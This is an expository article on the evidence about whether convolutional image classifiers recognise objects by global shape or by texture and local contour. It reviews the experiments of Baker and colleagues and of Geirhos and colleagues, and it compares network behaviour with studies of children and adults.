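# Shape and texture in convolutional networks: the evidence on whether they classify by global shape

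## Convolutional networks, shape and texture

A convolutional network is an image classifier built from layers of small filters, each applied at every position of the image or of the layer below. Such networks, trained on large collections of photographs, name objects about as accurately as people do. Vision scientists therefore asked whether the networks also recognise objects as people do, mostly by shape. From 2018 on, a series of experiments suggested that the networks instead classify by texture and small pieces of contour, with little or no use of an object's overall form. Researchers still dispute how far this holds, partly because different experiments measure different things and call them all "shape".

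### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, often covering 3 by 3 pixels and all three colour values, which makes 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. For example, a greyscale filter might have three rows that each hold the weights -1, 0 and 1. If the constant is 0, the filter outputs 0 over a uniform patch, because the products cancel, and 3 over a vertical edge with dark pixels (value 0) on the left and bright ones (value 1) on the right. Applying the filter across the whole image produces a map of where such edges lie. VGG-19, a 19-layer network that appears throughout this literature, has 64 filters in its first layer and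 so produces 64 maps.

Filters in the second layer work on those maps in the same way, which lets them respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one at a corner. A pooling step between some layers keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block of a map, which halves the map's width and height. Pooling also discards a little information about position, since the pooled map often stays the same when an edge moves by one pixel. The last few layers of VGG-19 are fully connected, which means that every unit receives input from every position in the maps below. The final layer has one score $z_i$ for each class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

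The network learns its filters during training rather than having them designed by hand. The weights start at random values. For each labelled photograph, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct label, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises that probability. The standard training set comes from the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition competition with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct label is the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which it is among the first five. When Baker, Lu and colleagues reviewed the competition in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), the best network had a top-5 error below 3%, compared with about 5.1% for people.

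A network's classification accuracy does not show which cues it uses. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network reaches them, and in photographs shape and texture nearly always point to the same label. For example, a zebra's stripes normally appear within a zebra's outline.

### How much of the image reaches a unit

One might hope to settle the matter from the architecture, by asking how much of the image a unit could respond to at all. The region of the input that can affect a given unit is its receptive field. If a layer has filters k positions wide, the width of the receptive field grows by the rule

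$$r_{new} = r_{old} + (k - 1) \times (\text{product of the strides of all earlier layers})$$

where the stride is the number of positions a filter moves between one application and the next. Strides matter because, after a pooling step with stride 2, neighbouring positions in a map stand for places two pixels apart in the image. A single pixel has r = 1, and the first layers of VGG-19 then go as follows.

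| Layer | k | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2×1 = 5 |
| 2×2 pooling, stride 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 1×1 = 6 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 2 | 6 + 2×2 = 10 |

Early units thus respond to patches far smaller than most objects. But receptive fields grow faster after each pooling step, and by the same calculation they are 252 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, wider than the network's 224-pixel input image.

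The architecture of a convolutional network allows it to use an object's whole form but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, two units could both have receptive fields that cover an entire picture of a cup. One might respond only when a handle-like arc sits beside a cylinder, while the other adds up the evidence for arcs and for cylinders, wherever they are. Cutting the picture into pieces that leave the arc and the cylinder intact, then shuffling the pieces, would hardly change the second unit's output. Training could produce either kind of unit, and only experiments can show which it did produce.

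### One cup, three cues

On a cup with a speckled glaze, the speckle is the texture, a surface pattern that repeats over a region and can be described with statistics that ignore position, such as the number of specks per square centimetre and their average size. Local shape is the form of a part or a small piece of contour, such as the curve of the handle or the corner where the handle meets the wall. Global shape is the overall form, determined by how the parts and contours are positioned relative to one another.

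*Recognition-by-Components* (1987), by the psychologist Irving Biederman, gives a clear example of the difference between local and global shape. An arc joined to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc joined to the top makes a pail. A classifier that had full information about the parts but none about their arrangement could not tell the two apart. *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes global shape as having less to do with individual elements than with how they fit together.

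Texture, local shape and global shape are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. The bristles of a hairbrush each have a shape, but Biederman thought it unlikely that anyone identifies many single bristles before recognising the brush; the bristles work as texture until someone looks closer. Typewriter keys are similar. The line between local and global also depends on scale, since a cup's handle is part of the cup but has an overall form of its own. Specks in the cup's glaze have edges, so a filter that responds to small curves may respond to them as well as to the rim. Experimenters who claim to have removed texture, or to have destroyed global shape while sparing local shape, have chosen a scale at which to do it, and another scale might have given a different result.

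### Availability, reliance and preference

The question "Does the network use shape?" can mean several things, and much of the later disagreement comes from presenting an answer to one version of the question as an answer to another.

Shape information is available in a network if the network's internal activity contains it, whether or not the network's decisions depend on it. The usual test is to record that activity for many images and train a simple classifier to sort the images by shape from the recordings. This test is easy to pass. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, noted that even a very simple one-layer filter model carries enough information to sort their test shapes into the groups that people see, although its own measure of similarity does not match human judgement.

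A network's reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when an experimenter removes that cue. Its preference is the cue that decides its answer when two cues disagree, as in a picture of a cup with the surface of an orange. A network can prefer a cue but rely on it very little. For example, a hypothetical network might have 90% accuracy on photographs and 85% on the same photographs without texture, yet give the texture's label for four out of five images in which shape and texture conflict. It prefers texture but loses only five percentage points without it, because it can use shape instead.

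Baker and colleagues used the term "the latency problem" for the gap between the information available in a network and the information it uses to classify. If altering texture ruins a network's accuracy, shape evidently does not dominate its decisions. Shape may still be latent in the network, overshadowed by cues that predicted the training labels better. Showing that shape is absent takes several kinds of test and a decision about what "absent" means, because a trained network may lack a feature that it would learn with more training. In their 2020 experiments, Baker and colleagues therefore retrained networks in two ways. They adjusted only the connections into the final layer to test what a network could do with the features it had already learned from photographs, and they adjusted every connection to test what the architecture could learn.

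### Why shape was expected to matter

The expectation came from studies of people, particularly small children. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object and said "This is a dax." Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the object as a blue wooden U about two inches square. The researchers then asked the children whether each of several other objects was a dax. Some had the same shape but differed in size or were made of cloth or sponge, while others had the same size and surface but a different shape. The children extended the name to objects with the same shape. According to Smith and Pereira (2009), in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words*, they did so even when the objects were 100 times the size of the original. Developmental psychologists call this the shape bias, and it is a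 preference in the sense used above.

Children do not show a shape bias at first. Smith and Pereira report that children of 12 to 18 months do not attend systematically to shape when they name and sort things, but increasingly do so between 18 and 30 months, as their vocabulary grows. Teaching can bring the change forward. In one study, 17-month-olds played once a week for seven weeks with four pairs of objects. The members of each pair shared a shape and an invented name but differed in colour, texture, material and size. In the final test, which began two weeks after the last session and used new objects and new names, these children generalised by shape. Children who had instead learned names for groups organised by texture or colour did not. More than 70% of the nouns that a typical two-year-old knows refer to objects of similar shape, so learning names tends to reward attention to shape.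 One could reasonably expect a network that learns a thousand names to develop a shape bias too.

*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, a study of early word learning, points out that the standard objects in the dax task have very simple shapes, that the correct choice matches exactly in shape, and that the alternatives share no parts with it. A child can therefore succeed without analysing an object into parts or registering how the parts relate. The task shows that children favour shape over texture and size, but it does not show whether they use global shape.

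Adults can clearly recognise objects well without texture. Biederman, Blickle and colleagues (1988), in *Empirical Analyses and Connectionist Modeling of Real-Time Human Image Understanding*, summarised experiments in which people named or verified pictures of objects shown for a tenth of a second. Simple line drawings of an object's main parts took no longer to identify than fully coloured, textured images. The comparison may somewhat favour shape. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision*, argued that the photographs may have been at a disadvantage because edges are harder to extract from a photograph than from a drawing.

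In other experiments described in the same summary, people could not recognise an object after the experimenters deleted the bits of contour that show where one part ends and another begins. People could still identify the object when the experimenters deleted as much contour or more from places where a smooth continuation could fill the gap. Biederman based his theory on findings of this sort. He proposed that people match an arrangement of simple volumes, such as blocks and cylinders, against memory, and that colour and texture usually play only a secondary role when people first recognise an object.

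### Early evidence that networks learn shape

Most tests of networks published before 2018 seemed to show that they, like people, recognise objects by shape. Kubilius and colleagues showed drawings of 61 common objects, each in colour, in greyscale and as a plain black silhouette, to three networks trained on photographs. These were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that began the rise of convolutional networks in 2012. Accuracy in colour was about 80 to 90%, though none of the networks had trained on drawings. It fell by about 15 points in greyscale and by another 30 or so for silhouettes, to roughly the 40% that Baker and colleagues cite for this study. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw the same pictures for a tenth of a second. They were also considerably less accurate on silhouettes, but more accurate than the networks overall. Some of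 the networks' mistakes looked like confusions of shape (a grasshopper for a bee), but others did not (a whistle for a lion).

Forty per cent is far above chance, so the outline alone carries a good deal of information that these networks can use. But a silhouette preserves both the overall form and every corner and curve of the outer contour, and a network could reach 40% using either.

The rest of the study has the same ambiguity. One experiment used nine invented shapes that varied in overall envelope (tall, square or wide) and in whether they looked spiky, smooth or cube-like. People and the upper layers of the networks grouped them by the spiky, smooth or cube-like look, while simpler vision models grouped them by envelope. Kubilius and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence of human-like shape perception, but spikiness is visible in almost any short stretch of contour, so the networks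 could have detected it without using global shape. In another experiment the networks, like people, generally treated a change such as parallel edges becoming non-parallel as larger than a change of equal physical size that only altered a measurement. Their errors tended to involve whether a part's main axis was straight or curved, a difference that people notice readily. Because this is a property of the whole part, the errors look in hindsight like a hint that the networks may have been less sensitive to larger-scale shape, though the experiment used only 22 sets of stimuli.

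A year later, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind applied the children's task directly to networks in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each triple of images contained a probe, an object that matched it in shape but not colour, and one that matched it in colour but not shape. One triple consisted of a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They recorded the activity that each image produced near the top of Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and gave the probe the label of the alternative whose activity was closer to the probe's. They measured shape bias as the proportion of probes that received the shape match's label, so 0.5 means no bias. It was 0.68 on 50 triples of photographs from a developmental psychology laboratory and 0.97 on 30 triples from an image search.

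The variation in shape bias was less expected. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. Their average bias on the laboratory photographs was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05, although all 15 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The bias of a single network also fluctuated considerably during training. Bias and accuracy were not significantly correlated. A shape bias measured on one trained network is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

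Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour rather than texture. Two tuning forks probably share a smooth surface as well as an outline, so a network that matched them by surface pattern and a few small contours would have scored as strongly shape-biased. Experiments that tested shape against texture followed in 2018. Baker and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with the surfaces of other objects, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another.

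## Silhouettes, outlines and scrambled shapes

Baker and colleagues (2018) tested two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, on altered pictures of objects without modifying the networks. In four of the five experiments, the objects kept their shape but lost their usual surface. In the fifth, the researchers altered the shape itself. Every object belonged to one of the 1,000 classes the networks had learned, so the right label was always available.

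### Objects with the wrong surface

The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects such as hammers and vases. Baker and colleagues covered each one with the surface of a different object, taken from a photograph. They gave a teapot a golf ball's dimples, a camel a zebra's stripes and an aeroplane an otter's fur. People name these shapes easily, though only pilot studies support this. VGG-19 was the only network tested in this experiment. Its top label matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4. Its top five labels included the shape's for 8 images and the texture's for 7.

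VGG-19's top label matched neither the shape nor the texture for 31 of the 40 images. The network usually assigns at least 90% of the total probability to the correct label for an ordinary photograph, but here it assigned an average of about 10% to the shape's label, and a few successes, such as the abacus and the trombone, raised that average. Its top three labels for the aeroplane with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", none of which looks like an aeroplane or an otter.

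Later summaries have tended to oversimplify the result. Texture determined the first choice only 4 times out of 40, but *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, says that when texture and shape conflicted, the networks "classified based on texture". That description does fit the teapot, for which VGG-19's first choice was "golf ball" and "teapot" received a probability of 0.41%, according to Lab Manager's *Can Artificial Intelligence Tell a Polar Bear from a Can Opener?*

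Artifacts and animals differed much more clearly. The shape's label reached the top five for 7 of the 20 artifacts but only 1 of the 20 animals, and its average probability was 17.9% for artifacts and 1.75% for animals. Baker and colleagues also compared just the shape and texture labels, ignoring the other 998. The shape's label was more probable than the texture's for 14 of the artifacts but only 3 of the animals. The animals account entirely for texture's overall lead of 23 images to 17.

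The researchers considered several explanations. Training may teach a network to discount texture for artifacts, since sofas vary in upholstery far more than leopards vary in coat. An animal's outline also changes with its pose, so it is a less dependable cue. Or the network may respond only to small pieces of contour, which distinguish a hammer from other tools better than they distinguish one four-legged animal from another. The later experiments best supported this last explanation.

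### Glass figurines, outlines and plain silhouettes

A foreign texture might have kept the network from using shape information. The next three experiments therefore tried to remove the misleading texture.

The second used photographs of 20 glass ornaments, ten animals and ten artifacts. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of them. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site" and a polar bear "can opener". Many of the other wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, such as "water jug", so the glass texture was misleading too. VGG-19's top five included the correct label for only two ornaments. "Great white shark" came fourth, with a probability of 2.6%, and "grand piano" came second, with 20.6%, behind "radio telescope". Baker and colleagues then tried five more glass pianos with nearly the same overall form, and VGG-19 missed them all. Some detail of the first photograph must have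 made the difference, but not the keys, since the network still did well when the researchers covered or blurred them.

The third experiment used 40 outline drawings, thin dark contours on a white page, and again neither network's first choice was ever correct. VGG-19 had a correct answer in its top five for only two drawings, and only under generous scoring that accepted "wine bottle" for a beer bottle and "cup" for a coffee mug. "Envelope" appeared in its top five for 19 of the 40 drawings, most likely because a white page with thin black lines resembles a photograph of an envelope. Other wrong answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that the network treated the drawn line as a thin object. People see a closed outline as the edge of something that fills the space inside, but these networks have no obvious mechanism for deciding which side of a line the object is on. Baker and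 colleagues acknowledged that a system could fail on drawn lines for this reason and still use the edges of surfaces in photographs.

The fourth experiment used the 40 silhouettes from the first, filled with plain black. VGG-19 now had the correct label in its top five for 20 of them and AlexNet for 15, broadly in line with the roughly 40% that Kubilius and colleagues had found. VGG-19 again did better on artifacts, with 13 correct, than on animals, with 7.

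| Images | Number | Correct first choice, VGG-19 | Correct in top five, VGG-19 | Correct in top five, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes with another object's texture (scored by shape) | 40 | 5 | 8 | not tested |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

Baker and colleagues supported the negative results by comparing the correct label's probability with chance, which is 0.1% for an even split among 1,000 labels. VGG-19 gave the correct label less than that for 15 of the 20 figurines and 28 of the 40 outlines. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because networks usually concentrate their probability on a few labels. If five labels receive 90% of it, the other 995 average 0.01% each, so a label can have a much higher probability than most others and still fall below chance.

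Their second comparison was more informative. For a glass goose, for example, they compared the probability VGG-19 gave to "goose" with the average for the other nine animals in the set. The correct label's probability was below that average for 7 of the 10 animals and 5 of the 10 artifacts. For the outlines, it was below average in 18 of 40 cases. The researchers interpreted both results as no better than guessing. But one or two high values can pull an average up, so a network that was guessing would probably have fallen below it more than half the time. VGG-19 may therefore have picked up a little shape information from the outlines.

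Colour mattered a great deal. When Baker and colleagues made the same silhouettes white on a black background, the number with the correct label in the network's top five fell from 20 to 7. When they made them red on white, it fell to 9, and the red cannon brought "fire engine" into the top five. Black may have helped because the training photographs include objects standing against a bright sky. The researchers rightly took the drop as evidence that surface strongly influences these networks. But the drop also weakens the conclusions one can draw from the outlines and figurines. The network failed on most of the white silhouettes even though their contours were exactly the same as those of the black ones, so failure on a picture does not show that a network is unable to use the shape in it.

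### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

VGG-19's wrong answers on black silhouettes gave some idea of what it used when it was right. One silhouette showed a simplified bear, with the main points of its outline joined mostly by straight lines. People saw a bear at once. VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability of 0.03%, and its top five contained "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch" rather than other four-legged animals. A warplane's overall form is nothing like a bear's, but it has straight edges and a few short, rounded ones, as this silhouette did. For a silhouette of an electric guitar, VGG-19's answers included "shovel", "hatchet" and "assault rifle".

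Baker and colleagues based their local contour hypothesis on such errors. According to this hypothesis, a trained network uses the orientation and curvature of short stretches of contour, and the way neighbouring stretches meet, but not their arrangement across the whole object. This would also explain why artifacts were classified more accurately than animals. The claw of a hammer or the long thin tubes of a trombone are almost enough to identify the object, whereas telling two animals apart often depends on proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

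The fifth experiment tested the idea on six silhouettes whose correct label was already among VGG-19's top five guesses: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. The researchers cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local contour but destroyed the overall form. They also made a second version of each that kept the overall form but had a sawtooth edge all the way round.

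VGG-19 ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six scrambled objects. It missed only the shirt, for which it answered "sweatshirt". With the sawtooth edge, the correct label was not in the top five for any of the six objects, and it ranked 96th on average. The network's answers included poodles and Scotch terriers, presumably because a jagged edge looks like curly fur.

Two groups of ten students took the same tests, one group for each kind of alteration. They saw the six altered silhouettes mixed with 24 normal ones and wrote down what each picture showed, first with one second of viewing and then with as long as they liked.

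| Object | Scrambled, 1 second | Scrambled, no limit | Sawtooth, 1 second | Sawtooth, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 28.3% | 36.7% | 91.7% | 96.7% |

The average of 28.3% for scrambled objects at one second agrees with the 28% in the abstract. The results section gives 23.33%, which does not fit the scores for individual objects.

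VGG-19 could still classify objects when scrambling destroyed their overall form, but it failed when sawtooth edges changed their local contour. People did the reverse. Together, the network's two results show that it neither withstands every kind of damage nor fails under every alteration. A classifier that detects particular pieces of contour regardless of their arrangement would produce the same results.

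Still, the correct label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the scrambled ones (for sawtooth edges the factor was 58.7). If VGG-19 only added up pieces of contour, and scrambling preserved every piece, the probability should not have fallen. But cutting up a silhouette damages some local contour, as Baker and colleagues acknowledged, and can create new corners where the parts meet. The fall could come from these local changes, from some sensitivity to arrangement, or from both, and this experiment cannot separate them.

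The sawtooth test has a similar complication, because the jagged edge both removed useful local contour and added contour that pointed to other classes. The result is good evidence that local contour outweighs overall form when VGG-19 classifies silhouettes, but weaker evidence that overall form has no effect.

### From failure on drawings to absence of shape

Baker and colleagues went further, concluding that networks trained for object recognition do not appear to "represent global shape at all". There are several reasons to doubt that these experiments can support such a strong claim.

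The six objects are a small and unrepresentative sample. The researchers chose silhouettes that VGG-19 already classified correctly, and five of the six are artifacts, which are the objects most likely to be recognisable from a single part. A network that used proportions to tell a camel from a horse, but needed only a claw to recognise a hammer, might have produced similar results. VGG-19 classified five objects correctly in the scrambled version but incorrectly in the sawtooth version. None changed the other way, and a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06. The large difference in probabilities makes a chance result unlikely, but six objects are too few to show much about how far the pattern extends. The key test also used only VGG-19, and both networks in the study were several years old by 2018.

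The scoring also affects the comparison with people. VGG-19 succeeded if the correct label was among its top five, so scrambling an object could move that label from first place to fifth without affecting the score. The students could give only one answer each, in their own words. Buckner complains in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers examine machine performance closely but seldom look as closely at how they select and score the human equivalent.

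Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble" even if they see it in much the same way. He expects that people asked to list labels for the dimpled teapot would put "golf ball" high on the list. That seems right, but it explains only one of the network's two departures from human answers. Philip Kellman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, told Lab Manager that "golf ball" was a perfectly reasonable answer, but that he found it alarming that "teapot" was not among the network's choices.

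The most serious objection is that the networks were trained on photographs, not silhouettes. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023) argues that a network could use both local and global shape in photographs, but that only some of the features it learned might still work on silhouettes. If the local features still work and the global ones don't, the network will appear to have only local features. Ruling out global shape would require testing the network on the kind of images it was trained on.

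Firestone makes a related point with a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology, between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). Babies drop their toys as if unaware of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so they evidently know more about gravity than their handling of toys suggests. He applies this distinction to the "crucial divergence" between artificial and biological vision that Baker and colleagues described. Perhaps the networks could classify by shape, but their training never required it.

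The objection that the images were unfamiliar to the network is strong against the figurines and outlines, and the effect of colour on silhouettes supports it. It is weaker against the fifth experiment, because the scrambled and sawtooth images were both unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why VGG-19 coped with the scrambled images but failed on the sawtooth ones. Even so, the result may hold for silhouettes and not for photographs.

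Baker and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection that silhouettes are unfamiliar to the networks. They claimed to answer only whether trained networks use shape, not whether training could make them use it or what a formal analysis of their computations would show. They also argued that the networks' wrong answers matter more than their failure to give the right ones. AlexNet's first choice for the silhouette of a lion was "goose", and VGG-19's for a porcupine was "bald eagle". An unusual viewpoint might explain why a network misses the correct name, but if it had registered the overall form, its wrong answers would probably be animals of roughly similar form. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the networks can register the overall form of a silhouette, and they may be unable to if such images are unfamiliar.

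### Networks retrained on circles and squares

In 2020 Baker and colleagues returned to the question. To make the test images more familiar to the networks, they retrained them on simple drawings before testing them on altered versions of those drawings. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* accepts that this is closer to a fair test.

They replaced AlexNet's 1,000-class output layer with two units, one for circles and one for squares. The layer below has 4,096 units. If their activities are $a_1$ to $a_{4096}$, the score for "circle" is

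$$s_{circle} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j a_j$$

and the score for "square" has the same form with its own weights. Restricted retraining changed only these last weights, so the network could give its 4,096 existing features more or less influence but could not acquire new ones. Unrestricted retraining also changed the weights that determine what each $a_j$ responds to.

The training set contained 16,000 outline drawings, ranging from little more than a dot to nearly the full size of the image. On drawings held back from training, AlexNet's error rate was 1.7% after restricted retraining and 1.0% after unrestricted retraining. VGG-19, which was tested only with restricted retraining, had an error rate of 2.3%. So features learned from photographs were enough to separate two kinds of outline, even though networks of the same kind had almost completely failed to name outlines in 2018. However,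 telling a circle from a square is much easier than choosing one label from a thousand.

In the test figures, local contour conflicted with overall form. Four were squares with sides made of small half-circles, and four were circles made of small corners. AlexNet classified all four squares as circles and the two large circles as squares. It classified only the two small circles by their overall form, perhaps because their corners were too small for the filters to detect as corners. AlexNet gave the same eight answers after restricted and unrestricted retraining, and VGG-19 gave those answers too.

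This shows a strong preference for local contour, but the training had given the networks no reason to prefer anything else, because detecting corners and straight edges was enough to solve the original task. The researchers accepted this and built a second training set, with circles and squares made of straight segments, squiggles, clouds or stars. Each kind of element appeared in 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares, so it could not be used to predict the correct label. AlexNet learned this task almost perfectly too. It now classified six of the eight test figures by overall form (all four circles and two of the squares), up from two. VGG-19 classified four by overall form, also up from two.

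AlexNet did about equally well with restricted retraining, so it had not needed new features. The retraining had evidently given more influence to existing ones. Those features may not have been sensitive to the whole figure, because the task could also be solved using local differences in tilt. Around a training circle, each element is tilted by 12 to 60 degrees relative to its neighbour, while along a square the difference is either 0 or 90 degrees. A filter that covered a few neighbouring elements and blurred their details could detect a gradual turn without registering the whole figure.

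In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues tested for this in three ways, all using the AlexNet from the second experiment that had been retrained without restrictions. They first formed circles and squares from short straight lines, each tilted at random. This usually preserved the overall shape but removed the regular change in angle from one line to the next. The network labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares, so it answered "circle" almost every time. The paper gives its accuracy as 59.3%, but those counts come to 1,409 out of 2,738, or 51.5%. The printed figure matches the paper's stated total of 2,378 images, which is probably 2,738 with two digits swapped.

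They then took the four test figures whose answers had changed after the new training and broke them into large, disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave the same four answers as before, each with a probability of at least 96%. Finally, they drew a circle from fewer and larger corners. The network labelled it a square, with a probability of 84.6%, although it had classified every circle made of smaller corners as a circle. It seems to have learned to detect curves with coarser filters, which could not smooth over corners above a certain size. If it had learned what a circle looks like as a whole, the larger corners should not have mattered so much.

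The results of the three tests agree, but each test has a weakness. Random tilts can alter the overall form of a small figure, as Baker and colleagues conceded, and may also make a coarse filter fail for reasons specific to the filter. The test with larger corners used only one image.

The fragments raise a different problem, because the network had only two possible answers. A large fragment of a circle is still an arc, and a person who had to choose between "circle" and "square" might well say "circle" too. The researchers did not test people on these figures. They did compare the scores that the network computes before converting them into probabilities, because two images can receive the same probability from quite different scores. They found no reliable difference between whole and fragmented figures, but with only four figures, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

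A further test used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to rely more on shape. After retraining on plain circles and squares, it reached 97.5% accuracy on held-back drawings. It then classified nearly every new figure as a circle, except for true squares, a rectangle and a right-angled triangle. Baker and colleagues reasonably found no evidence here that the network used global shape. But the answers do not fit the local contour hypothesis well either. One figure classified as a circle was a rectangle with extra corners attached to its sides, which had only straight edges and right angles.

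Recordings from inside AlexNet were also hard to interpret. In the second layer, the activity for a plain circle was most similar to the activity for a circle made of corners, as expected if early layers registered overall form. But when the researchers compared figures of different sizes and positions, the most similar pairs were those that matched in size, even when they differed in both local contour and overall form. The two circles may therefore have produced similar activity only because both were large and covered the same part of the image.

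### What the two studies leave open

The conclusions in both papers are firmer about networks trained in the usual way than about what other training could achieve. In 2018 Baker and colleagues suggested training on fuller scenes, or on images in which texture and local shape give no help. They suspected that neither would be enough, but said that only experiments could settle it. The 2020 experiment with clouds and stars tested this kind of training, which seems to have produced coarser local features. The researchers then suspected that a network whose signals pass only from lower layers to higher ones will not learn the arrangement of parts if it can tell the categories apart by local contours.

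Baker and colleagues gave two reasons why networks might not learn global shape. Training tends to settle on the simplest rule that separates the classes, and global shape may almost never be the simplest. Convolution may also be unable to represent abstract relations between parts, in which case no choice of training images would help. Their example was a dog made of a few tilted rectangles. People see the dog straight away, but AlexNet ranked 32 other classes above all 120 of its dog classes. They thought that recurrent networks, in which signals also travel within a layer or back to earlier layers, might be necessary, though probably not sufficient.

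Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, report that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations, which Baker and colleagues had doubted. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* reports that purely feed-forward convolutional networks failed to integrate shape globally, while networks with recurrent connections, or with residual connections that let signals skip layers, showed weak selectivity for shape.

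## Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture

Baker and colleagues filled a teapot's outline with the dimples of a golf ball, which erased every contour inside the outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used a technique that replaces an object's surface but keeps many of its inner contours. Their best-known cue-conflict image has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability, and none of its top three labels was a cat. These images became the standard test of whether a network relies more on shape or texture, so later researchers have examined them closely.

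### How style transfer works

Style transfer combines the content of one image with the style of another. The method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) passes an image of random noise through VGG-19. It then adjusts the image's pixels, but not the network's weights, until the network's activity resembles its activity for the content image in one respect and for the style image in another.

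For content, the computer compares activity position by position in one of the higher layers. If $F_{ik}$ is the activity of filter $i$ at position $k$ for the new image, and $P_{ik}$ is the corresponding activity for the content image, the mismatch is

$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,k} (F_{ik} - P_{ik})^2$$

A cat's ears therefore have to appear where they were in the photograph.

For style, position should not count. The method uses a description of texture that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) had introduced in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Gram matrix. Its entry for filters $i$ and $j$ is

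$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where the sum runs over all positions in the layer. Suppose one filter responds to dark stripes, another responds to orange, and the layer has four positions. If stripes and orange both occur at positions 1 and 3, each filter's outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0, and the entry is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If both move to positions 3 and 4, the entry is still 2. If the stripes stay at 1 and 3 while the orange occurs at 2 and 4, the entry is 0. The matrix thus records which features occur together but not where. Researchers still use it to describe texture, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

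Summing over positions does not remove the arrangement inside a unit's receptive field. When Gatys and colleagues made a "texture" from an ordinary photograph, the overall layout disappeared but small regions survived intact, and including higher layers made these regions larger. By the rule given earlier, the highest layer they used for style transfer has receptive fields 156 pixels wide. VGG-19's input is only 224 pixels wide, so a texture in this sense could include much of a clock face.

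This also complicates a result that Geirhos and colleagues cite as evidence that texture might be enough to classify ImageNet. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so knowing where in the layer each feature occurs evidently adds very little. But receptive fields in that layer are wider than the image, so a single unit's activity could still reflect an object's overall form.

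The computer minimises a weighted sum of the two mismatches, $\alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$. Usually no image matches both content and style perfectly, and Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that the two "cannot be completely disentangled". With a heavy weight on style, hardly any of the photograph remains visible. How clearly a cat shows through elephant skin therefore depends partly on the weights the experimenter chooses.

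### Sixteen categories and 1,280 images

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds for the shapes, ten per category, and 48 images for the textures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used images of many copies together, such as bottles side by side. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and replaced any source image that at least one of these networks misclassified.

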